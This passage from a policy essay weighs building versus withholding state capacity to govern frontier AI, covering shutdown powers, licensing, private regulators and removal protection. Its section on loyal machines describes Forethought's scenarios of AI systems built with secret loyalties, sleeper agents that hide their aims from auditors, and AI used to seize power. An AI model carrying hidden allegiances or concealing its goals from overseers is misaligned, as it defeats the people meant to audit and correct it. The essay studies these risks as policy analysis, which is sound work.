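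Someone still has to pay for the filters and install them, and a building owner gets only part of the benefit. It is also unclear what the equivalent of an air filter would be against an AI system much more capable than its human opponents. Buterin takes this danger seriously. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of decentralized defense, he would accept a global off switch in an emergency. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he says that if legal liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only with fresh weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to switch off only a particular rival's chips, though on-chip controls raise other objections.

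### "They would build it anyway"

The main reply to all these critics is that refusing to build a tool restrains only governments that respect the refusal. A government willing to misuse a chip registry would presumably be willing to create one. Farrant and Paganelli criticize Buchanan on related grounds, saying that his constitutional limits depend on angels to write and enforce them, whereas Hume relied on knaves throughout. A decision not to build has the same weakness, because it binds a successor only if someone has the power and the motive to enforce it.

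History gives the reply some support. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. Supporters of building capacity early expect states to do the same with AI.

The export restrictions on Anthropic are more direct evidence. The government had no kill-switch law, so it used a law written for other purposes, and the models stopped running even though that law fit poorly. Lawfare explained that the most natural thing to control as an export was a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use a model, so controlling them would not have affected ordinary users. It would have affected foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the problem.

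The improvised version was also worse in some ways than a proper law would have been. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to win approval. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". He dislikes the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but says that such a process at least has published reasons, a route of appeal and limits set by Congress. Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño therefore wants Congress to create a narrow regime bound by statute. This is a significant concession from a critic of licensing, because it accepts that the government had power even without a law.

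That reply is weaker than it seems, because an improvised power is often easier to challenge in court. In the 1990s the EFF, a digital rights group, fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that code is a form of speech. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A statute that clearly authorized such measures would have made a challenge harder. Congress can write limits into a statute, but a president who dislikes them will try to read the power broadly and the limits narrowly.

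### When delay is worth having

If a bad government can eventually build the tools it wants, its predecessors can still delay it by not building them first. The length of the delay depends on the tool. An official can draft a model shutdown order in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to find out who owns every large cluster of chips and what each customer runs on it, or to recruit people who can judge which model would be best for identifying anonymous critics.

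Suppose a president with eighteen months left in office wants detailed records of chip use that would take two years to collect. The term would end before the records were ready, unless an earlier administration had already collected them, in which case the president could use them immediately. Declining to build such capacities in advance therefore protects more against the misuse of detailed records than against a sudden shutdown order. This counts against the view that information-gathering is safe and emergency powers are the main danger. Refusing to create a statutory shutdown power still helps, but mostly by weakening the president's case in court.

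Delay is also more valuable if people can see what the government is doing. Opponents have a chance to organize when a president has to ask Congress for money and authority, but they may have none if the president can quietly redirect an existing office. Delay is of little use against a ruler who can wait because they no longer have to fear elections or courts.

Declining to build a governance tool delays a good government as well as a bad one. If the next crisis is a dangerous model and the administration is honest, two years without experts or records could be disastrous. The value of abstaining therefore depends on which emergency is likely to come first and how much of the harm a bad government could do without the tool. The case for abstaining is strongest for tools that would save an abuser years of work but an honest government only weeks. A permanent record of what every customer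 does with AI chips may be one such tool, if an honest government could get the few records it needs by asking the companies during an investigation.

Delay is also more useful if other institutions grow stronger in the meantime. Barak points out that Congress and the courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive. He wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have access to strong AI models, partly because an AI system can search huge numbers of documents in which officials might hope to hide wrongdoing. If the executive alone gets better at using AI, a bad president could face weaker opposition after a few years of delay than before.

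## Whether withholding state capacity leaves power with AI companies

If a government declines to build tools for testing or stopping AI models, others can still build the models, and somebody still has to decide who may use them, what outsiders learn about them and which safeguards they carry. People who worry about weak states conclude that declining is not a neutral choice. If officials cannot test a model, see how a company uses it or block its release, those decisions stay with the developer, and often with a few executives.

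### Decisions that companies make alone

Companies decide who gets their strongest models and in what form. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), employees of AI developers could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, in the spring of 2025, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. Companies can also withdraw access. When the government imposed export restrictions in June 2026, Anthropic chose to comply by shutting off two models for everyone.

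Companies also control much of what outsiders learn about their internal use of AI. They run new models in-house for months before release, and in April 2025 no rule required them to tell the public what those models could do. California and the European Union now require incident reports, but the public learns little from these about an unreleased model that is doing exactly what its owners want. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system. If nobody oversees them, they could begin using it to gather power for themselves.

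Companies also largely choose their own safeguards. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) examines ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI systems. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the subject.) To meet the standard, a business must adopt a policy on responsible AI, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep logs, but it decides for itself what fairness means and how to measure it. A company could probably drop a safeguard and still meet the standard if it first changed its objectives.

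Without state capacity, AI governance is left mostly to the companies' discretion, though people can still sue them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that tort law, which covers wrongful injury to people or property, is in effect the current American system for governing frontier AI development, and that it does the job badly. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so courts seldom establish the facts or set a precedent. When they do, the standards come from judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI. A lawsuit also needs a victim who knows what happened, so lawsuits are a poor check on anything a company does in secret.

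### Loyal machines and exclusive access

AI company executives still depend on engineers who can quit or talk to journalists, just as presidents depend on soldiers and civil servants. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for the research organization Forethought, is about what happens if AI removes that dependence. They consider systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, well beyond what AI could do in April 2025. They identify three risk factors.

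With singular loyalty, AI systems openly obey one leader. With secret loyalty, they appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. With exclusive access, a few people have powerful capabilities that nobody else can match. Any of these three arrangements could help the head of a company or a state.

| Risk factor | Company leaders | Heads of state |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | An executive replaces engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction, however unethical. | A president, as commander-in-chief, presses for military robots that put presidential orders ahead of the law. |
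| Secret loyalty | An executive has AI systems build a hidden allegiance into their successors, which pass it on until the army buys one. | An official could try the same thing, but has less control over how a company trains its models. |
| Exclusive access | An executive demands unmonitored use of the best model, saying that monitoring slows work down. | A president demands it for national security, then uses it to plan elections and find legal loopholes. |

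The factors also reinforce each other. An executive whose AI workforce is openly loyal can tell it to build the next generation of AI systems to be secretly loyal, and no human employee needs to know. Outside auditors may miss the secret loyalty because the company's systems are better at hiding it than the auditors' systems are at detecting it.

The evidence for parts of this argument is thin. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. But in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to detect, and thought it would be very hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing. The rest of the argument relies on scenarios. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely saw even an attempt, because soldiers stayed loyal to democratic institutions and expected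 other soldiers to do the same. The risk of a coup in these democracies therefore depends heavily on how many soldiers are replaced by machines and who writes the machines' instructions.

A president seems to have a shorter route to seizing power than an AI company executive, since a president already commands an army. An executive would have to sell the army compromised systems, hack the ones it has or build a private force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that the president's route has usually been hard because a government has to avoid antagonizing its security forces too much, and their members can refuse orders. Automation weakens both restraints. The executive's route is longer but much harder for outsiders to see, especially if the state has nobody who can examine a model.

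*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, starts by supposing that AI reliably does what its operators want. Who those operators are would then matter far more. The post warns of states that no longer answer to their citizens and are more stable and more totalitarian than any before them, and it names only a handful of groups working on the danger. *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* summarizes a profile of the same problem from the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The profile describes how automation lowers the value of human labour, gives small groups large AI workforces and might put one developer far ahead of all the others.

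Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if it leaves most people in the world severely disempowered for a long time. Very little of what AI companies decide today comes close to that. A company that cuts off its customers or hides an embarrassing test result has too much power in a more ordinary sense, and competition law or disclosure rules might be enough to deal with it. The argument that weak states leave power with companies is therefore easy to accept for ordinary harms, but for extreme ones it depends on forecasts about future AI.

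### Remedies that need a capable state

Developers could adopt many of Forethought's remedies without government help. They could train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They could split the work of building a model among separate teams and have several people review all the code. They could also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and keep copies in several safe places, so that later tampering would be noticeable.

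However, the insider Forethought fears most is a senior executive, who could cancel these measures, so someone outside the company has to be able to check on them. A proper audit for secret loyalties needs access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full change history. Few companies would volunteer all that. A law could require it, but only a state with competent staff could tell whether the auditors had received everything they needed. Several other remedies also require competent government staff, such as making companies get approval before especially dangerous projects, or buying military AI from several independent suppliers and comparing the results.

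Checking a head of state requires other safeguards. Forethought wants companies to write limits on government use into their contracts, because a government cannot change a contract on its own. A government can still pressure the company, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. Forethought also wants technical experts in the legislature as well as the executive, and wants companies to share information about their models' capabilities with representatives of all major parties. It admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would never try without an easy opportunity.

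### Why the corridor is narrow

Bullock and colleagues apply to AI the idea that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" between despotic and absent states. This idea gives a more general reason to fear a weak state, which fails to keep order or enforce rights, so people lose their liberty to whoever is strongest locally. The corridor is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to expand their power, and freedom lasts only while each keeps pace with the other. This balance depends on history and technology, and no constitution can guarantee it.

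As one example, they cite research by Van Noort suggesting that when many people work in manufacturing, mass protest becomes more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthens ordinary people against autocratic elites and makes democracy more likely. If AI takes over most work, people may lose some of that leverage, whoever owns the AI.

AI could also change how much a state can see. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and the political scientist James C. Scott called a society "legible" when the state can measure it. An AI system could watch every security camera continuously, while private citizens and criminals could use AI to create false identities or financial structures too complicated to follow. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between surveillance and concealment, but they don't predict which side will win.

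They also show that a state can become oppressive without anyone intending it. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty intersection, and police usually ignore it. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them, and in 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software for it. Once machines can detect every small offence, laws that were tolerable because officers ignored most breaches may become harsh. The test used earlier, p > L / (G + L), assumes that a good controller does no harm, but this example suggests that even a well-meaning one may do some.

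The theory fits AI companies less well. In the narrow corridor, the state is balanced by society, meaning citizens who can organize and push back. Bullock and colleagues include companies, individuals and civil society groups among the "non-state actors" that AI might strengthen. But a company can gain power as the state loses it, without citizens gaining any. A government could then be too weak to control its country's largest AI developer but still strong enough to control everyone else.

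### When state and company power add up

State power and the power of AI companies sometimes offset each other, depending on how they are connected. Many people who want a stronger state to restrain AI companies assume that they do. As before, let p be the chance that the people running the government are trustworthy, and let q be the same chance for the leading AI company. Suppose that p and q are both 90%, and that whether one group is trustworthy is independent of whether the other is.

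| Arrangement | Chance that someone can abuse the power | With p = q = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse needs both the government and the company | (1 − p) × (1 − q) | 1% |
| Either one can commit the abuse alone | 1 − p × q | 19% |
| The government commands the company's systems | 1 − p | 10% |
| The company controls its regulator | 1 − q | 10% |

Advocates of a counterweight have the 1% case in mind. Their opponents fear that a stronger state would add another possible abuser, which is the 19% case. The two 10% cases are more dangerous than the percentage alone implies, because one party then has the power of both and can do more damage with it.

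The 1% figure also assumes independence, but a bad government would look for a company willing to help. If three companies have suitable models and the government needs only one of them, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the chance of abuse rises from 1% to 2.7%. Competition among AI companies therefore protects the public better against a rogue company than against a rogue government. Buying from several suppliers helps against a rogue government only if the abuse would need all of them to cooperate.

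A government could gain control of a company's systems by bringing frontier development into one national project. Forethought accepts that such a project might reduce racing and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But the army and the civil service would then depend on a single supplier, and no rival would have the skill to check its work. The project could therefore create the same danger that people fear from private executives. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president centralizes AI to control it, but the project's director makes every new system secretly loyal to himself and later has combat robots surround the White House.

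Companies can also influence the state. Ball points out that regulators of a complicated technology know less about it than the companies do and find it hard not to defer to them, even when nobody is corrupt. He says technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and he worries at least as much that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, will capture a regulator to slow AI down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns, however, that a company or country with a temporary lead could use it to shape national and international regulation and so make the lead permanent.

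Tax revenue might tie governments to AI companies even if nobody plans it. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. Forethought suggests that the same might happen to a government that collects huge tax revenue from AI companies. It would have good reason to protect the companies and less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

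A stronger state is not necessarily more independent. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) observes that AI raises a state's capacity while making its leaders depend on the companies that supply the AI. The same contract can therefore increase a government's power over its citizens while weakening its position with its supplier. Rulers have long divided their armed forces into rival units to make coups harder, and the paper considers a digital version of this strategy. The digital version helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control, a condition that mathematicians study as the "hitting set" problem.

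For example, suppose a government could regain control of hijacked systems in three ways: a court order that cloud company A would have to carry out, an army backup that runs on A's servers, or a manual shutdown by company B. Company A can block the first two alone, but it needs B's help to block the third. If B's shutdown commands also travel over A's network, A can block all three alone. The government would still appear to have three safeguards, held by a court, an army and a second company. It would need engineers who understood how its systems fitted together to notice the problem.

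### Licensed private regulators

Some people hope to avoid the choice between powerful officials and unsupervised companies by giving oversight to private organizations. Hadfield and Clark call their version a regulatory market. The government sets outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and private regulators develop ways of achieving them and apply for licenses. AI companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, explains that this need not reward the laxest regulator, because every regulator has to show that it achieves the government's outcomes to keep its license. Regulators compete on cost and convenience instead.

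Hadfield and Clark do not want to leave the outcomes themselves to industry. They warn of a "democratic deficit" when private standards bodies make political choices. In 1836 a private institute in the United States developed safety standards for steam boilers, which kept exploding on riverboats. Preventing explosions was an uncontroversial goal, whereas people disagree about what counts as a biased AI system. Yet the committees that write international AI standards consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use them, and the public has to pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen of them, under a license that forbade sharing the text.

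Ball builds on their idea but makes it voluntary. His scheme has seven parts.

1. A legislature authorizes a public commission to license private regulators that have technical and legal skill and are independent of the industry.
2. AI developers can choose to join one of these regulators, which publishes safety and security standards and audits each member every year.
3. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort for harm that users cause by misusing its models.
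4. The commission periodically audits the private regulators and decides whether to renew their licenses.
5. A developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent loses its legal protection.
6. A private regulator can withdraw the protection from a member that breaks its rules.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a private regulator that is itself negligent, for instance by ignoring violations.

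When the commission revokes a regulator's license, every company that the regulator certified loses its protection. Ball intends this to make careful companies avoid a lax regulator, since one reckless company could cause the others to lose their protection too. He admits that this is a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use, because a commission might hesitate to expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits over the conduct of one.

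He prefers this to a central agency partly because private bodies can adopt new technology faster and attract private money. The federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has struggled to get funding even though both parties support the controls. He also thinks companies would share secrets more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that might use them in an enforcement case.

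The scheme does less to address the concentration of power. A company with something to hide could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. Companies that joined would face standards aimed mainly at preventing physical injury and property loss, and the law would bar the commission from considering most other matters. Ball does want developers to check training data for security flaws, which might expose some secret loyalties. But the legal protection that attracts companies covers only misuse by customers, so it does not cover an executive who secretly uses an unreleased model to gain power.

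Ball acknowledges that the scheme also needs a public body, a commission from which the private regulators get all their authority. In a federal version, its members would include the heads of government science and technology bodies and people appointed by Congress and the president. A president who controlled the commission could threaten a regulator's license to punish a company it had certified. Ball tries to limit this risk by denying the commission broad rulemaking power and having it judge applicants only on technical ability. These limits probably make L, the harm a bad controller could do, smaller than it would be with a large central agency. They could also make G smaller, because a commission without its own experts may not be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

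Legislatures have begun to adopt parts of the idea. A 2025 California bill would have given companies some protection from liability if they opted into certification, but it stalled, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). A California Assembly committee analysis of a later version describes a public commission that would write the criteria for designating verifiers and the procedures for suspending auditors. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, promotes independent verification, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his framework. Illinois already requires third-party audits of AI developers, and a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the auditors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

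Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on September 9, 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent verifiers and the other orders a state agency to create a registry of AI auditors. A software trade association opposed both bills, while OpenAI supported them. OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the rules are weak, but the state will need people who can judge whether auditors are too lenient with the companies they examine. The registry need not open until January 1, 2029, and auditors in California can work without registering until then.

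## The case for building capacity with legal limits on its use

Ball tries to keep his commission safe by giving it few powers. Others would give public bodies substantial powers and use the law to control what officials do with them. They hope to keep most of G, the good a tool does under a good controller, while removing most of L, the harm it does under a bad one.

Legal limits can work if outsiders can tell honest uses of a power from dishonest ones. An official who wants to stop a dangerous model can usually show a judge the test results and apply the same standard to every company. If the official instead wants to punish a critic, there are probably no such results, and the official would rather not apply the standard to anyone else. Requiring officials to give evidence and treat companies alike takes an honest official some time, but it may ruin a dishonest one's plan. Under that requirement,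 the June export restrictions that Frazier criticized would have forced the government to restrict other companies' similar models too or explain how they differed.

Suppose a power to block AI models does 100 units of good under a good controller and 100 units of harm under a bad one. Suppose also that moderate limits would prevent 80% of the harm and 10% of the good, while strict limits would prevent 95% of the harm and 70% of the good.

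| Limits | G | L | Chance of a good controller needed | Expected value if that chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% | 60 |
| Moderate | 90 | 20 | 18% | 68 |
| Strict | 30 | 5 | 14% | 23 |

With these invented numbers, strict limits beat moderate ones only if the chance of a good controller is below 20%, and at those odds the power is hardly worth creating. The best limits barely hinder an honest official. It is much harder to estimate how much abuse a real limit would prevent, because a dishonest official will look for ways around it.

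### Devices that limit a power

A purpose limit is a clause that says what officials may use a power or a piece of information for. A statute could let a testing body share its results only to prevent severe harm, and make any other sharing a crime. Such a clause works best when the purpose is narrow and someone outside the agency can notice a breach. It works badly if the purpose is "national security", which can cover almost anything, or if a later legislature adds purposes one at a time.

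Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. They want these mainly to keep regulation flexible, but a trigger also limits officials' power. If a shutdown power applies only to models that pass a particular test of hacking ability, officials cannot use it against a chatbot just because it annoys them. However, whoever runs the test controls when the power can be used.

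A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This makes a power easier to end in the United States, where Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to repeal a law over the president's veto, but either chamber can let a power expire by not renewing it. Legislators may still renew a power out of habit or fear. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act that were due to expire. A sunset clause should also require officials to delete the records collected under the power, since a chip registry remains useful to an abuser after the law behind it has lapsed.

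Court approval makes officials persuade a judge before they act. They have to put their reasons in writing, and a later court can compare those reasons with what they did. But approval takes time, and judges may know little about AI or hear only one side. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence surveillance inside the United States, usually hears only from the government and has approved the great majority of applications. A judge deciding whether to block a model is more likely to hear both sides, because the developer would normally know about the case and have lawyers.

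A right to sue lets people challenge what an official has done. It puts little burden on an honest government if the courts dismiss weak cases quickly. But an AI company that needs approval for its next model may not want to sue the office that grants it, and the people a tool harms may be the company's users, who don't know what happened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and others who feared government surveillance could not sue because they couldn't show that it was certain to affect them soon. A statute could help by requiring officials to notify the people they investigate once secrecy is no longer necessary.

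Public disclosure helps outsiders monitor the government. Officials have good reason to keep some test results secret, since criminals could use a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards. They have much less reason to keep the rules secret, and people need to know the rules to check whether the government applies them equally. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that because the White House has not published its testing framework, outsiders do not know which models it covers or who has access to it.

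Inspectors general work inside an agency, where they can read files the public can't see, investigate misconduct and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. But they can only report and recommend, and the president can dismiss them. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again.

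Split authority keeps any single office from both finding a danger and acting on it. One body might test a model, another decide whether to block it, and a third hear the appeal. Someone who wants to abuse that authority then has to win over or replace several groups of people. But if one president can dismiss the heads of all three bodies, the split offers much less protection than it appears to. How much less depends on how far the Constitution lets Congress restrict dismissals, and the answer to that changed in June 2026.

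### What *Trump v. Slaughter* did to removal protection

Fixed terms and removal protection let officials refuse an improper order without losing their jobs. Congress used both for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the failings listed in the statute.

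Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot enforce every law alone and so relies on subordinates to do it on the president's behalf. Because the president answers for what they do, Roberts reasoned, the president must be able to dismiss them at will. He cited Madison's argument in the First Congress in 1789 that the legislature had no right to reduce this power.

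The FTC had been an exception since 1935, when the Court held in *Humphrey's Executor* that its work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts found this distinction unworkable and overruled what was left of the decision. The FTC issues binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them in-house, and sues in federal court. The opinion treats each of these as executive power. Under its reasoning, an agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". An office that could fine an AI developer or block its model would almost certainly meet that test.

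Roberts also argued that letting the president remove officials at will protects the public, because voters know whom to blame and dismiss when one person is responsible. An agency insulated from the president, he said, often just becomes more subservient to Congress. This is a serious argument against assuming that independent officials would control an agency well. But accountability to voters depends on elections and on voters finding out what happened, so it offers little protection against a president who uses an agency to avoid losing the next election, or who uses it in secret.

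When the Supreme Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it normally strikes out that clause and leaves the rest of the law in place, so a new agency could lose its independence but keep its powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a concurring opinion, and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers without the protection. Gorsuch added that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take them back. Drafters of an AI law could address this by specifying that the agency's powers end if a court strikes down its safeguards.

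### The independence that remains

Congress can still create independent bodies to help with its own work. The Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may count as assisting Congress. A body that tested AI models and reported to Congress might therefore keep its removal protection, provided it had no power to regulate companies. If developers refused to give it access to their models, Congress might have to use its own subpoenas, as in the joint committee that Marsh proposes.

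This suggests putting testing and enforcement in different branches of government. A president who wanted to hide a favoured company's bad test result would then have to silence a testing body that reports to Congress. The arrangement would do less to limit emergency powers, because the people who order a shutdown would still work for the president.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a possible exception because it may follow the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not fully control. An AI agency has no such tradition to follow. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court left in place an order preventing the president from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration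 had not let her argue her case before dismissing her. Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, that lifting the order would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment". So even a valid removal protection may be worth little without a hearing.

*Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can still limit the removal of lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head. *A President Unbound*, a critical article on the decision, notes that in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court let Congress protect an independent counsel who investigated senior executive branch officials. The Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* may also affect the job security of civil servants, who would include most of a testing body's engineers.

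Fixed terms are still possible in a weaker form. Madison once proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President", with the Senate's consent required for each new term. Such a term gives the Senate a regular chance to reject a bad official, but the president can still remove a good one at any time.

Congress can also make it harder for an agency to act by requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to block a model, even when seats are empty, and the president's party holds three seats. If the president dismisses the two opposition members, the remaining three cannot block anything until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. That would hinder a president who wanted to shut down a critic's model, but help one who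 wanted to shield a friendly company from the commission. Two ordinary vacancies could also leave an honest commission unable to block a dangerous model.

### Four proposals for blocking a model

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth. None had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act (now sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

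| Proposal | Who tests models | Who decides | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | The government | Whether the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government | Whether the company has won approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards and whether the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
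| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who can certify themselves | A federal court, on a petition from Commerce | Whether Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk |

Under the three congressional proposals, a company that objected would normally have to sue after the government had decided. American courts that review an agency usually ask whether it had the authority to act, followed the right procedure and gave a reasonable explanation, rather than making the decision themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the court would decide every question itself, "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

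The model's status during a dispute is at least as important. Under MONITOR it stays unreleased until the company gets approval, so an official could hurt a company by doing nothing, and courts usually find a delay harder to deal with than an order. Under Anthropic's draft the government has to win the dispute before it can stop the model. This greatly reduces the harm a vindictive official can do, but it leaves the public exposed if the model is dangerous and the hearing takes weeks.

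FRONTIER does more to monitor companies than to restrain the government. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the version that Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have given companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights, even if nobody had been harmed. It would also have required the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry. This usefully splits authority, because the executive does not judge the auditors alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and would have overridden state laws. The revised bill would no longer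 override state laws.

SAFE gives the government the most power. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, which would help against the secret misuse that Forethought fears. The federal testing body could also limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. A dishonest controller could set tight limits for a critic and loose ones for a national project. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises due process and says the emergency power would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The strength of these safeguards would depend on who has to be convinced that the danger is serious, and how soon.

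According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. They criticize the delay because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay also raises a concern about misuse, because officials could have the power to halt a model well before there are standards to show whether they used it fairly.

### Whether strict limits make the law too weak

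Anthropic's draft has the strictest limits on the government, and safety advocates attacked it when Politico published it in October. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The word "imminent" is also a problem because the best time to stop a model may be months before anyone can say when or how a catastrophe would happen.

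The draft's critics also attribute it to Anthropic's wariness of the government. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it fears the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch." Such a company has an obvious interest in strict limits, but it also has first-hand evidence of why they might be necessary. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some other complaints.

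A law could drop several of the draft's weaknesses and still require the government to go to court, because those weaknesses don't protect the public from officials. Letting evaluators certify themselves mostly helps companies rather than restraining a president, because auditors who need no license can compete by offering the easiest audit, as Charlie Bullock has warned. Preventing state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds takes power from bodies that do not answer to the president. And because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

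Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in September for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. These demands are compatible with strong protections for companies, because a government that sets a strict standard can still be required to prove to a judge that a particular model fails it. A precise standard also makes the case easier to judge, since the two sides can argue about test results rather than how much concern is warranted.

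American courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. An AI law could similarly let Commerce halt a model at once, provided it published the order, which would lapse unless a court confirmed it within a few days. The court would weigh the harm from blocking the model against the harm from leaving it available, and Commerce could not issue the same order again without new evidence. These limits would barely hinder an honest official. They would still leave a few days in which a dishonest one could do damage, especially just before an election, so the statute might require a hearing within hours if the order affected political speech.

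### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

All these safeguards rely on people, who may obey an unlawful order before any court hears about it. Engineers can build a few limits into chips or cryptography instead, and could also build respect for the law into the AI systems that officials use. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the person they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, under which people who act on someone else's behalf have an independent duty to obey the law. An employer therefore cannot escape responsibility for a crime, or profit from it, by having an employee commit it.

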